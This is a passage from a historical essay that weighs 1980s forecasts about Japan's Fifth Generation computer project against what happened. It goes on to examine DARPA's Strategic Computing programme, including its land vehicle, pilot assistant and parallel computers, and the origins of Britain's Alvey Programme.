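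The CIA's technology analysts replied in early February and said a longer assessment would follow. When the agency released the file in 2010, it withheld the 26 pages after the covering note, so the released pages do not show what odds the analysts gave Japan.

### The sceptics

John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, had also visited ICOT. His review of the book for the magazine *Reason*, *The Fifth Generation* (McCarthy, 1984), split the project into an easier and a harder part. He considered making parallel machines for logic programming straightforward engineering, and had little doubt that ICOT would manage it. He was much less confident that ten years would be enough to make the intelligent use of knowledge the centre of computing, partly because the planners had not defined how intelligent the machines should be or what they would be used for.

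McCarthy's main objection was that some of the goals required scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. His example came from his own field, common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a person see, for instance, that a cup of coffee won't stay put on a sloping roof. When he asked at ICOT who was working on it, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that the subject suited engineers on three-year loans from computer companies anyway. He added that the project, with about forty people, was still a tiny part of Japan's computer research.

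In his text for *Reason*, McCarthy applied the same reasoning to an American response. He argued that the Apollo programme had worked because its planners knew at the start how to reach the moon and needed no new science, so they could push the planned work and ruthlessly cut everything else. In AI, nobody could predict which research would matter, so the same discipline might cut the work that was needed. A single national plan might also go to whichever group was best at politics. McCarthy recalled that the integrated circuits of the 1980s came from an approach the government had refused to support in 1960. He wanted researchers to propose their own goals and compete for money, and he welcomed the new industry consortium MCC as a second source of funds.

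The two sides disagreed mainly about what AI still needed. A ten-year plan with milestones made sense if AI was like the car in 1890, but if AI still lacked basic ideas, such a plan would probably produce the machines on time without making them intelligent. McCarthy agreed with Feigenbaum and McCorduck that knowledge engineering would become more important. He also thought they were properly cautious about the kind of American project they wanted, a generous judgment given that they had called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems.

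Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology relied more on the field's record. In The New York Review of Books in October 1983, he pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, had announced in 1958 that there were machines that think, learn and create. He expected the Japanese to build "some remarkable hardware" but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought their prospects for anything like full success were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

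The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden was optimistic about AI but didn't think it depended on Japan. In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), she expected solid progress in several core areas within ten years and pointed out that researchers in various countries were already working on each of them.

David H. D. Warren, the Prolog specialist, is harder to classify. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982) gave his early personal view of the project and the reactions to it. He believed in logic programming, so he was hardly an opponent. But in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, written after ICOT had finished most of its work, he described the original plan as "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives. He wrote that people took a while to understand what Fuchi really had in mind. Like McCarthy, he also came to believe that ten years of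 basic research "cannot be tightly laid down in advance".

### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Position in 1993 |
|---|---|
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: Japan may have an unequivocal advantage by the mid-1990s | Wrong; Japan had no such advantage and MITI was giving ICOT's software away |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: knowledge engineering dominates computing by the 1990s | Wrong, though many companies used expert systems |
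| Feigenbaum and McCorduck: America falls behind unless it organises an effort | Untested, because America did organise one |
| Buzbee, Ewald and Worlton: American research may come to depend on foreign supercomputers | Right about Japan's competitiveness, wrong about dependence |
| McCarthy: the parallel machines will work, but common sense will probably not arrive in time | Right on both |
| Weizenbaum: remarkable hardware, nothing radically ahead of America, no full success | Broadly right |

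In 1993 the first forecast had about two years left, but nobody could reasonably expect it to come true, because even supporters such as Shapiro admitted that ICOT had not proved its approach superior.

Expert systems did better than the table may suggest. Feigenbaum led an American panel that visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and published its findings as *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (1993). In 1994 he told the Stanford University News Service that Japanese companies had made the technology a core competence in their industrial operations. One of them, Sekisui, estimated it was saving about $8 million a year. Expert systems had become useful in factories and offices, but they were far from dominating computing.

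Feigenbaum's own business experience also suggests that expert-system software was unlikely to give one country a decisive lead, because anyone could soon buy it cheaply. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalls that Teknowledge, a company that grew out of his Stanford group, spent a million dollars recreating a program for building expert systems. By the time the product came out, another company was selling a modest variation for $99.

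The warning about supercomputers was the most accurate of the alarmed forecasts. According to *Japanese Supercomputer Evolution*, Japan sold no supercomputers of its own before 1983, but its three manufacturers each produced about three generations of them in the following decade. By 1987 these machines were encroaching on those of Cray, the leading American maker, according to the aerospace magazine article *Supercomputer makers of Tokyo*. But Cray stayed in business, and American laboratories could still buy from it. The Japanese carmaker Nissan had also bought a Cray.

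MITI's superspeed project deserves little credit for this competition. It started in 1982 and was due to run until 1989, but Fujitsu and Hitachi announced their machines within about a year of its start. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History* traces the technology back to a Fujitsu machine of 1977. Buzbee, Ewald and Worlton were right to worry about Japanese supercomputers, but the danger to Cray came from products the companies were already developing when the project began.

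Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and expected industry to match or perhaps double that. At the exchange rates of the early 1980s, $450 million was roughly ¥100 billion, so the expected total was ¥200 to ¥300 billion. Ishikawa puts the final cost at ¥54 billion, and industry never contributed the matching money. The project was therefore at most about a quarter of its expected size. In dollars, the shortfall in government money almost disappears, but only because the yen had risen so much by 1993.

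### How the forecasts went wrong

**Observers treated Japan's announced goals as expected capabilities.** The Intelligence Community Staff called its attachment "Japanese Computer Specifications", although most of the machines in it did not exist. Feigenbaum and McCorduck switched between describing what the Japanese planned and what their computers were "going to" be, sometimes within a paragraph. Repetition made this worse, because an official who read about the targets in *BYTE*, then in the Los Alamos charts and then in Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book might think that three independent sources agreed, when all three relied on the same Japanese plan.

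Foreign readers could also misunderstand why Japan chose these goals. *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (Unger, 1987) connected Japan's bet on AI with the difficulty of using written Japanese on computers, and argued that more computing power would not remove that difficulty. The difficulty would have made a machine that understood speech attractive in Japan even if no one there had wanted to overtake America.

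**American assessments treated two separate Japanese projects as one threat.** MITI ran the supercomputer and Fifth Generation projects separately, along with a third for robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. *Science* reported that both appeared likely to succeed. The White House science office combined them in one question, though it apparently knew the difference, because it also asked the agencies whether they needed a "big number cruncher" or an AI machine. Two years later, an American report, Miller (1985), in *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, still treated them together and called this "a deliberate mixing of two technologies".

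Combining the two projects made the threat look worse than either did alone, because together they could seem as feasible as faster supercomputers and as valuable as thinking computers. Faster supercomputers were clearly feasible, but the market for them was small. Miller put it at about 60 machines a year worldwide, worth $600 million, or around 1 percent of the computer industry. Thinking computers would have been worth far more, but nobody knew how to make them.

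Many of the forecasters stood to gain from an American response to Japan. Feigenbaum had helped found two companies that sold AI software, and in his oral history he says that DARPA had always funded his main research project very strongly. In their book, he and McCorduck quote a Pentagon official who offered to fund an American Fifth Generation project if someone could think of a good defence application. Weizenbaum complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck promised "other compelling reasons" and then gave only military ones. The Los Alamos forecasters worked for a laboratory that wanted faster machines, and one purpose of the 1982 tour was to tell Japanese manufacturers what the US Department of Energy needed.

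The historian Colin Garvey argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that AI researchers had lost credibility in the 1970s by promising too much, so Feigenbaum tried to persuade officials to fund AI by warning that Japan would get it first. Garvey notes that Feigenbaum praised Japan's project in an invited talk in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration, but back home toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Feigenbaum later said that his book "definitely helped sell" DARPA's Strategic Computing programme by winning over congressional staff.

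Parts of Garvey's argument go beyond the evidence. Someone can admire a project and also fear it, so the talk and the tour don't prove that Feigenbaum was insincere. His claim about Strategic Computing is evidence that he wanted the book to have influence, but he may well have overrated its effect. Garvey also writes that the United States founded MCC within months of the book. MCC was probably under way before the book could have had much effect, since the *National Journal* had already run an article on its head, Bobby Inman, in March 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves mention that Britain and France were working on plans. The announcement in Tokyo had set off the first responses, and the book could at most speed up or enlarge the later ones.

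Garvey also goes too far in calling the project no threat at all because it included no plans for commercial products. JIPDEC wrote of international competition and bargaining power in its plan, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted it accurately. ICOT's openness is a better argument against the alarm. In an October 1983 draft of his review, McCarthy mentions its conferences and journal in English and its welcome for foreign visitors. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck saw this openness as another reason to worry. They warned that Japan was casual about technological secrecy, so America must not let militarily useful technology slip away to it.

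The sceptics had interests too. McCarthy, a basic researcher, wanted money for unsolicited proposals in basic research. But his forecast deserves more trust because he divided the plan into parts, asked which of them needed a discovery, and checked whether anyone at ICOT was looking for it.

**Feigenbaum's false alarm about Japan does not seem to have harmed his career.** In 1992 the National Science Foundation and DARPA sponsored the panel on Japanese expert systems that he led. According to the Computer History Museum, he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994 and a civilian award from the US Air Force in 1997. These honours reflected a distinguished career, and it would have been absurd to withhold them over one bad forecast. But an official who had dismissed the Japanese project could have expected much more blame if it had succeeded.

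The forecasts were also vague. "Appears likely" and "perhaps by the middle of the next decade" are weak commitments, and both warnings left open what would count as success. Garvey adds that when the Fifth Generation project disappointed, many American computer scientists claimed they had never taken it seriously. By his account, none of them judged the Western programmes by the same standard.

### Was the alarm reasonable anyway?

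In 1982, people had good reasons to take Japan seriously. Its firms had taken the lead in memory chips, and its share of the whole semiconductor market was rising fast. Experts who had underestimated Japanese cars and chips did not want to make the same mistake with computers. Miller relied on this record and cited the VLSI project as proof that MITI could guide such an effort. But Japan had built its record by catching up, which made it good evidence about supercomputers, where Cray had shown what to build, and the forecasts there turned out fairly well. The record was much weaker evidence about machines with common sense, which nobody had built.

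Defenders of the alarm can also argue that it led people to act, and so may have prevented what it warned of and come to look foolish in hindsight. Miller suggested as early as 1985 that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress. This defence is fair for the claim that America would fall behind without an organised effort, because America did organise one. It is much weaker for the forecasts about Japan. American spending did not stop ICOT from building a translator, make it move away from Prolog, or keep its software tied to special machines. Those results came from the difficulty of the problems and from ICOT's own choices.

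One could also treat the Western response as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the feared loss never happens. Suppose that losing the lead in computing would cost a country $50 billion, and that a $1 billion programme would halve the risk. If the risk is 10 percent, the programme prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion, well above its cost. At 1 percent, it prevents only $250 million, so it is worth funding only if the research is valuable enough for other reasons. The decision therefore depends on how likely the country is to lose its lead. The White House science office asked for an estimate of that risk in January 1983, but neither the book nor the *Science* article had supplied one.

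## The US Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1993

Strategic Computing was DARPA's attempt to create machine intelligence by developing chips, parallel computers and AI software together and building the results into military systems. It ran for ten years and cost just over $1 billion, about 2.4 times as much as Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA's contractors produced useful parts, including speech recognition, planning software for the navy and very fast computers, but never combined them into the intelligent machines that DARPA had described to Congress. Around 1990, the agency quietly turned to supercomputers for science instead.

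*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the most detailed history of the programme. DARPA commissioned it but stopped paying before it was finished. One official had decided that a favourable history would look like a whitewash, and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The two historians saw more of the agency's records than an outsider could have, though not everything they asked for. They never found an official total for the programme's cost, so Roland obtained one through a freedom-of-information request. Although given to the cent, the figure is approximate, because the documents don't show whether they list money committed or money spent, and secret programmes moved funds in and out of the budget. A former DARPA manager estimated that these transfers roughly cancelled out.

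### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's dates

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme in September 1982. He thought three fields were ready for rapid progress: chips, computer architecture (the arrangement of a machine's processors and memory) and AI. He later drew them as a pyramid, in which better chips would make new parallel computers possible, and these would run AI programs that ran too slowly on existing machines. Much of the AI software would be general-purpose, so that the army, the navy and the air force could use the same expert-system package, with each adding its own rules.

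Kahn expected military uses to follow, but he didn't want to say in advance what they would be or when they would arrive. He compared research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described what they would find in the American West before they set out.

Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, supported the research but doubted that Congress would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a "technology base". Cooper had run a NASA space centre, and he wanted named military systems with a date for each stage. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip design specialist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite the proposal. Kahn found the new version inflammatory and agreed to supply the dates only if the document named no authors.

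The plan of 28 October 1983 contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's charts, which ran to 1993. But the military systems now came first. They would determine what the AI had to do, the AI would determine what the computers had to do, and the computers would determine what chips DARPA needed. Each armed service got one system:

- The army's Autonomous Land Vehicle would scout 50 km across country without a driver, at up to 60 km/h.
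- The air force's Pilot's Associate would monitor an aircraft's equipment, revise the flight plan and advise the pilot on tactics.
- The navy's battle management system would assess enemy forces, propose plans of attack and explain its reasoning.

These systems were far beyond existing technology. The planners estimated the land vehicle would need an expert system that had about 6,500 rules and could apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system would need a computer no larger than 15 cubic feet (0.4 cubic metres) that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what ordinary computers of the time could manage.

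The plan also had a timing problem, because work on the military systems would begin at about the same time as the research that was supposed to supply them. Engineers can't design a vehicle around a vision program when nobody knows what the program will need or when it will be ready. If they had used only existing technology, the vehicle would have had little connection with the new research. In a draft from July 1983, the planners admitted that they were counting on "technological breakthroughs". According to Roland and Shiman, the planners never worked out how results would get from the research projects into the military systems.

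### How DARPA sold the plan

Cooper had consulted members of Congress beforehand and learned that they wanted a clear benefit. A leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee thought the first request, for $50 million, was too small. Cooper and Kahn privately believed Japan was well behind the United States in AI, but Cooper still cited the Japanese threat when he spoke to members. President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme on 8 December 1983, about six weeks after the plan came out.

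The pyramid and dates together helped because each audience could find what it wanted. University researchers saw new money for their fields, officers saw equipment, and many in Congress saw an answer to Japan. Because these audiences wanted different things, it was hard to say later whether the programme had succeeded. At a 1985 conference, one participant said it had already succeeded because "We've got the money."

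Two senior engineers dissented in a Pentagon advisory report of December 1984. Frederick Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett ran the defence research company MITRE. Both doubted that AI was as ready as the planners thought. Brooks wrote that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". He recommended small but powerful computers, which commercial competition was already improving. This was good advice. In the 1990s, one of the self-driving cars that grew out of the programme ran on a commercial notebook computer. But Congress had funded the plan a year before Brooks's comments appeared.

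### The objections of computer professionals

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of an electronic discussion group that started at Xerox in 1981. Its members worried about nuclear war and objected to Strategic Computing on two grounds.

One concern was that researchers would help build "killer robots", even if they worked only on chips or software. CPSR's members expected that a scouting vehicle would soon become a robot tank. They asked who would write its rules for opening fire, and how a computer would recognise friendly troops or children in its path.

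They also thought that AI was too unreliable for such decisions, above all in nuclear war. Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles, in March 1983, and many people suspected that Strategic Computing was meant to hide part of its cost. Critics argued that nobody knew how to write such a complex program without errors, and that an error might start a war. When two senators asked Cooper whether a president would have time to make an informed decision before the system fired, he dismissed the question as hypothetical. Joseph Biden replied that he didn't want the missile programme "in the hands of a man like you".

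Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing was a cover for missile defence. Cooper thought missile defence wouldn't work, and he moved DARPA's research on it to a separate office. The two programmes became connected later, when that office helped pay for DARPA's parallel computers after budget cuts. The office's contributions reached $209 million by 1992.

CPSR was also right that the work was heading towards the autonomous weapons it feared. In 1986 DARPA added a "smart weapons" project for pilotless aircraft and bombs that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. The programme never produced such weapons, largely because the AI was as unreliable as CPSR's members had said.

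### Eight ways to run one programme

Cooper, Kahn and Conway all left DARPA in 1985, before most of the research had got far. Their successors had different ideas about how to connect the projects. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to manage the programme, including DARPA's usual habits:

| Source of the approach | How it was meant to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's tradition | Back risky research with large possible rewards | Gave no guidance on connecting projects |
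| Robert Kahn | Follow the most promising results | He kept the details in his head and left in 1985 |
| Robert Cooper | Let dated military systems pull the research along | He left in 1985, but the dates remained |
| Lynn Conway | Coordinate through panels, working groups and reviews | She fell out with Kahn and left in 1985 |
| Ronald Ohlander | In each AI field, pay one contractor to combine the others' work | He left in 1985, and his successors applied the idea unevenly |
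| Saul Amarel | Merge the offices for research and military systems | He spent much of his two years defending the budget |
| Jacob Schwartz | Fund whatever was already advancing quickly | He cut AI and favoured parallel computers |
| Stephen Squires | Raise a project's funding as its design proves itself | Worked well for computers, but not for the whole plan |

Funding was also unsteady. The planners expected to spend $150 million a year from 1986, but DARPA had about $104 million for Strategic Computing that year and $102 million in 1987, and spending peaked at $132 million in 1988. A law passed in December 1985 had forced automatic cuts in federal spending, and because Reagan exempted missile defence, other defence research lost more. Carnegie Mellon University got one experimental vehicle instead of five, and some of the military projects never received the parallel computers they were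 waiting for.

Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and openly rejected the plan. He compared DARPA to a swimmer struggling against a current, and thought it should wait for a good wave, like a surfer. Like McCarthy, he thought AI still lacked basic ideas, and he said trying to reach it with existing methods was like rowing to the moon. The office cut its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989.

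### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about the size of a small lorry. A camera took pictures of the road, and one program searched them for the edges of the tarmac and used them to calculate points along the middle of the road. A second program turned the points into a path, and a third compared the path with the vehicle's position and corrected the steering.

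In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, which is slower than walking. It steered by sight for 870 metres and used stored data for the rest. In the summer of 1987, with software from Hughes Aircraft, it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had chosen itself, using a digital map and its sensors. By that November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and could steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

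This was real progress, but the vision system was fragile. Shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt from other vehicles' wheels and low autumn sunlight on polished pebbles all confused it. The engineers needed a different program for each kind of road. One assumed the ground was flat. Another could handle hills but not bends, and a third that could handle both was too slow to use on the vehicle's computers. DARPA had originally planned for reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993, but had dropped that aim by 1987.

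The demonstrations made it harder to use new research. Clinton Kelly, who managed the military projects, had asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable and then "sort of added twenty percent". DARPA also added demonstrations. Martin's staff ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, and they chose safe, existing technology that would meet the next milestone. They had little time to try experimental software from the universities, and at first there was little of it to try. Some of the vision researchers did not get their contracts until August 1985, three months after the first demonstration.

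The day after the successful run in November 1987, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers for experiments, but few wanted to use it. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost over $13 million. The army, its supposed customer, had never asked for a robot vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was white and was too big and slow for a battlefield.

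Carnegie Mellon kept using its own van, which could carry researchers and run slowly while they tried out ideas. With money from a later DARPA programme, the university built a successor that reached 62 miles (100 km) an hour on the highway. It used neural networks, a method Strategic Computing had largely passed over.

### An assistant for pilots and a planner for the navy

Pilot's Associate was meant to combine five expert systems that would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, choose tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money because they hoped the work would help them win a big fighter contract.

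In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulator. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. But according to the Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, the computers took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The expert systems were also difficult to combine because each pursued its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers had to invent a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do so that the advice would be consistent.

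The Good Science Project says the air force then decided to prepare the system for real aircraft, but Roland and Shiman write that DARPA ordered the air force to stop experimenting and build a finished product with existing computers. Their account is probably more reliable because they draw on Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who managed the work and was shocked by the order. Officials called the final demonstration in June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system entered service in the 1990s.

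The naval project went much better. DARPA set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version of the software and told the developers what to change. The first expert system tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours.

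Even here, DARPA delivered less than it had planned. The navy got two useful expert systems, although the Pearl Harbor project alone was supposed to produce five. A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* impressed the navy but could not keep up with events as they happened. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to write it using invented data and wait for the navy to test it on real data.

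### Speech recognition, expert systems and DART

Speech recognition came closer to the plan than any other AI field. DARPA's researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds, plus silence. Statistical models estimated how likely each stretch of a recording was to be each sound. Sounds alone can't distinguish "right" from "write", so the programs also used statistics on which words tend to occur together. For example, "right" is much more likely than "write" after "turn".

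By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker with 95 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman add that it ran at "10 times real time", which in speech research usually means ten seconds of computing for each second of speech, but the Good Science Project says it kept up with the speaker. The planners had wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words in an office, and Roland and Shiman say the researchers achieved this by the end of the programme. The planners also wanted one that could recognise 500 words in very noisy places such as cockpits, but the version that pilots were testing in F-16 fighters by 1987 recognised 200.

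DARPA deserves only part of the credit for the methods. The Good Science Project points out that mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses were developing the statistical models before the programme began, and that Jim Baker had already used them for speech at Carnegie Mellon. The National Research Council also traces much of modern speech recognition to early work by statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists. Strategic Computing gave researchers money and faster computers to improve an approach that already worked.

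Expert systems did worse, although they had seemed the safest part of AI. DARPA paid two small companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to create general tools that could handle 30,000 rules and run five times faster than real time. Both companies produced tools that some contractors used, but neither could combine all the planned features in one package. Teknowledge's research director concluded that intelligent systems would, for the time being, "require intelligence on the part of developers". The contractors kept writing special software for each job.

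Some of that special software was valuable. The best-known example is DART, military logistics planning software that DARPA added to Strategic Computing after the programme had begun. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have" helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme spent on AI. They do not name the person who said so or estimate the savings.

The claim could be true. The programme spent about $20 million a year on AI research in 1986 and 1987, which suggests roughly $200 million over ten years, and moving an army to the Gulf was so expensive that a small improvement could have saved that much. But supporting the claim would require comparing the actual deployment with what planners would have done without DART. Even if the claim is true, it shows that DART was an excellent purchase, not that the 1983 plan worked, because DART wasn't part of that plan.

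### Chips and parallel computers

The MOSIS chip service was one of the programme's clearest successes. Making a single experimental chip was too expensive for most university researchers. MOSIS let them send designs over DARPA's computer network and arranged for a manufacturer to make several people's designs on one silicon wafer. In an early trial at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students received chips of their own design within weeks. Strategic Computing expanded the service, which Kahn had approved in 1979. MOSIS never became a commercial business, and DARPA kept paying for it because so many researchers benefited.

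Squires managed the work on parallel computers. He gave many designs a little money, then gave more to those that worked and could be scaled up. One was the Connection Machine, from a new company called Thinking Machines. The 1987 model had about 65,000 small processors. By 1988 it could sustain 2 to 10 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems, and DARPA placed at least sixteen of them with users.

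DARPA had wanted parallel computers for AI, but they were better suited to science. In a weather forecast, the programmer can divide the map in advance and give each processor one patch. AI programs are less predictable, so their work is harder to divide this way. Kahn had warned of this problem in his draft of May 1983, and it also caused trouble on ICOT's machines. By the late 1980s Squires was aiming for a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second, and machine intelligence had become much less important to him.

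Demand for these machines outside the government is hard to gauge. John Alic's review of the history, *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), notes that 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. DARPA changed what some computer makers built, but largely by making the government their customer.

### How the programme ended

In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, but DARPA never released it. The agency stopped publishing annual reports on the programme after 1988, and its director did not mention the programme by name when he presented the budget to Congress in March 1990.

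Several federal agencies wanted a joint programme for fast scientific computers and networks, and Congress approved it in the High Performance Computing Act of December 1991. Squires moved his parallel computers into the new programme, which was a better source of money. Its supporters justified the machines with "grand challenges", a set of very large scientific problems. Roland and Shiman think these problems were chosen to suit the computers Squires already had.

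In this respect DARPA was more flexible than ICOT, which kept building special machines after demand for them had fallen. DARPA had also bought special LISP computers for its researchers just as ordinary workstations were overtaking them, but it soon switched to workstations. In being flexible, however, DARPA gave up the goal that Congress had funded.

Congress did ask questions in 1993, but about the new programme. Critics complained that DARPA had favoured Thinking Machines and Intel, which together had about two-thirds of the commercial market for massively parallel computers (those with very many processors). In May the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that DARPA was "overemphasizing hardware" when software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. Roland and Shiman relate that the auditors also found DARPA had taken no part in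 any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' rivals.

Some concentration was a natural result of Squires's method of giving more money to the designs that did well. But sales are poor evidence that DARPA chose the best machines if it helped pay for them and placed them with users. The criticism of the software was more serious, because Squires had protected hardware from the 1986 budget cuts mainly by cutting software and programming tools. Squires lost his post in August 1993, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

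Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked whether the promises made ten years earlier had been kept. Roland and Shiman argue that Congress should require a review whenever it funds research on such a scale. Alic points out in *Issues in Science and Technology* that their book doesn't compare the programme with what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the research would have happened anyway. Alic still thinks it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, partly because complex technologies take so long to mature.

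### Why the parts did not fit together

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed as a system because its components still had to be invented. Like McCarthy in 1984, they contrast this with Apollo, where all the components were "in hand or within reach". Managers can give a late rocket component more people and money until it catches up, but they can't rescue a component that depends on a discovery in the same way.

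A combined system can be much less likely to arrive on time than any one of its parts. Suppose a robot vehicle needs five inventions, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving on time. If the chances are independent, all five arrive on time in only about a third of cases (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An agency that supports five separate projects with these odds can expect four useful results, but one that needs the whole vehicle probably won't get it on time. Even 80 percent is generous, since by some estimates about 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail.

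The successes mostly fit this explanation. Speech researchers had a working method to improve, and the parallel computers were useful without the AI meant to run on them. The naval project did combine results from different parts of the programme. Its demonstration in August 1986 included a language program from DARPA's research side that knew about 5,000 words, so officers could ask questions in their usual terms. But the language program already existed, and the developers could adjust it on the spot with the people who would use it. So a government can plan to combine parts that already work, even fairly new ones, but DARPA could not set a date for a vision system that nobody knew how to build.

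A reasonable defence of Cooper's approach is that trying to build a real system shows researchers what is missing. Lizza and his colleague Sheila Banks wrote in 1991 that Pilot's Associate had "often needed nonexistent technology", including better ways to reason with uncertain information and to check that an expert system works. The Good Science Project considers finding these gaps a useful result. It probably was, but an experimental system could have revealed the same gaps without a fixed schedule like the one that kept researchers' new software out of the land vehicle.

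Some insiders blame the budget cuts instead, and the constant changes of management can't have helped. Both make it harder to be sure the plan was impossible from the start. But the cuts fell most heavily on the parallel computers, whose 1986 budget dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. AI research lost less than a tenth of its money that year and got more the next, yet the computers did better. With more money, DARPA could have given Martin Marietta faster machines sooner, but the vehicle would still have needed a vision program that could cope with shadows.

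## Britain's Alvey Programme

The Alvey Programme was a five-year plan for British companies, universities and government laboratories to do research together on chips, software and AI. The government was to pay about £200 million of the planned £350 million, and the companies the rest. Unlike MITI and DARPA, the British government did not ask for a particular machine. The programme gave Britain more trained people and closer ties between companies and universities, but it did little for Britain's position in world markets, which it was supposed to improve.

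The most detailed account of the Alvey Programme's decisions is Keliher's doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), which draws on interviews with 61 industrialists, officials, academics, journalists and politicians. Keliher, an Australian civil servant on study leave, had no stake in the programme, but many of the people he quotes anonymously did.

### From the Tokyo mission to the Alvey report

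British AI research was weak in 1981, partly because of a report that the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council, which published it in 1973. Lighthill thought AI had a poor record, especially in robotics, and he had grave concerns about its future. Support for the field then fell, and several leading researchers left for American universities.

In September 1981 the council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), was planning another cut, of 25 percent over five years, to microelectronics funding. Laurence Clarke, of the electronics company GEC, chaired the SERC committee that stood to lose the money. He and David Thomas, who worked at one of the council's laboratories, decided to fight the cut by proposing a national programme so large that it would require more funding.

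MITI's invitation to the Tokyo conference arrived the same month. The Department of Industry sent six observers, who came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about building a new kind of computer. Clarke suggested a workshop to plan a British programme, and in January 1982 the six joined him and other researchers and officials at Abingdon, near Oxford. After four days the group recommended spending £250 million over five years solely on "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems", another name for AI.

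So Clarke and his colleagues already wanted a programme before the Tokyo conference, and the Japanese plan gave them an argument that ministers would listen to.

At the end of January the observers reported to senior people from the main British companies at a London hotel. Those present called for a formal inquiry, and some of the industrialists suggested John Alvey of British Telecom as its chairman. They knew him from his earlier work buying equipment for the armed forces.

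Alvey's committee started work in April 1982 and reported in September. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review of a memoir co-written by the programme's director, reports that Alvey spent about an hour of the first meeting trying to get the members to start from market demand. He gave up, and they agreed to discuss "enabling technologies" instead. They chose chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the "man-machine interface", which covered speech, image processing, displays and ease of use.

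The Abingdon workshop had wanted chips and software in order to make AI possible, but in the committee's plan AI was one of four fields and got the least money. Most British AI researchers were academics, and the committee had no academic member until Roger Needham of Cambridge joined after the first meeting. Members from the chip makers and the software companies disagreed about whose field mattered more, so they gave both more money than the workshop had proposed. The industrialist who prepared the chip section told Keliher that it was largely an "editing job" on the draft for ESPRIT, the European Community's programme.

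### Why ministers approved it

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives came to power in 1979 opposed to this kind of policy. In 1978 Sir Keith Joseph, later her industry secretary, said that governments could not identify winners in advance, that winners did not need taxpayers' money, and that "losers waste it". He was still in the Cabinet when the Alvey report arrived.

It helped that industry had drawn up the plan. A former senior official told Keliher that ministers were happy for an industry to have a strategy as long as they didn't have to write it themselves, because they expected to get it wrong. The Confederation of British Industry, which usually argued against public spending, supported the programme before the 1983 budget. Thatcher telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask whether companies would lend staff.

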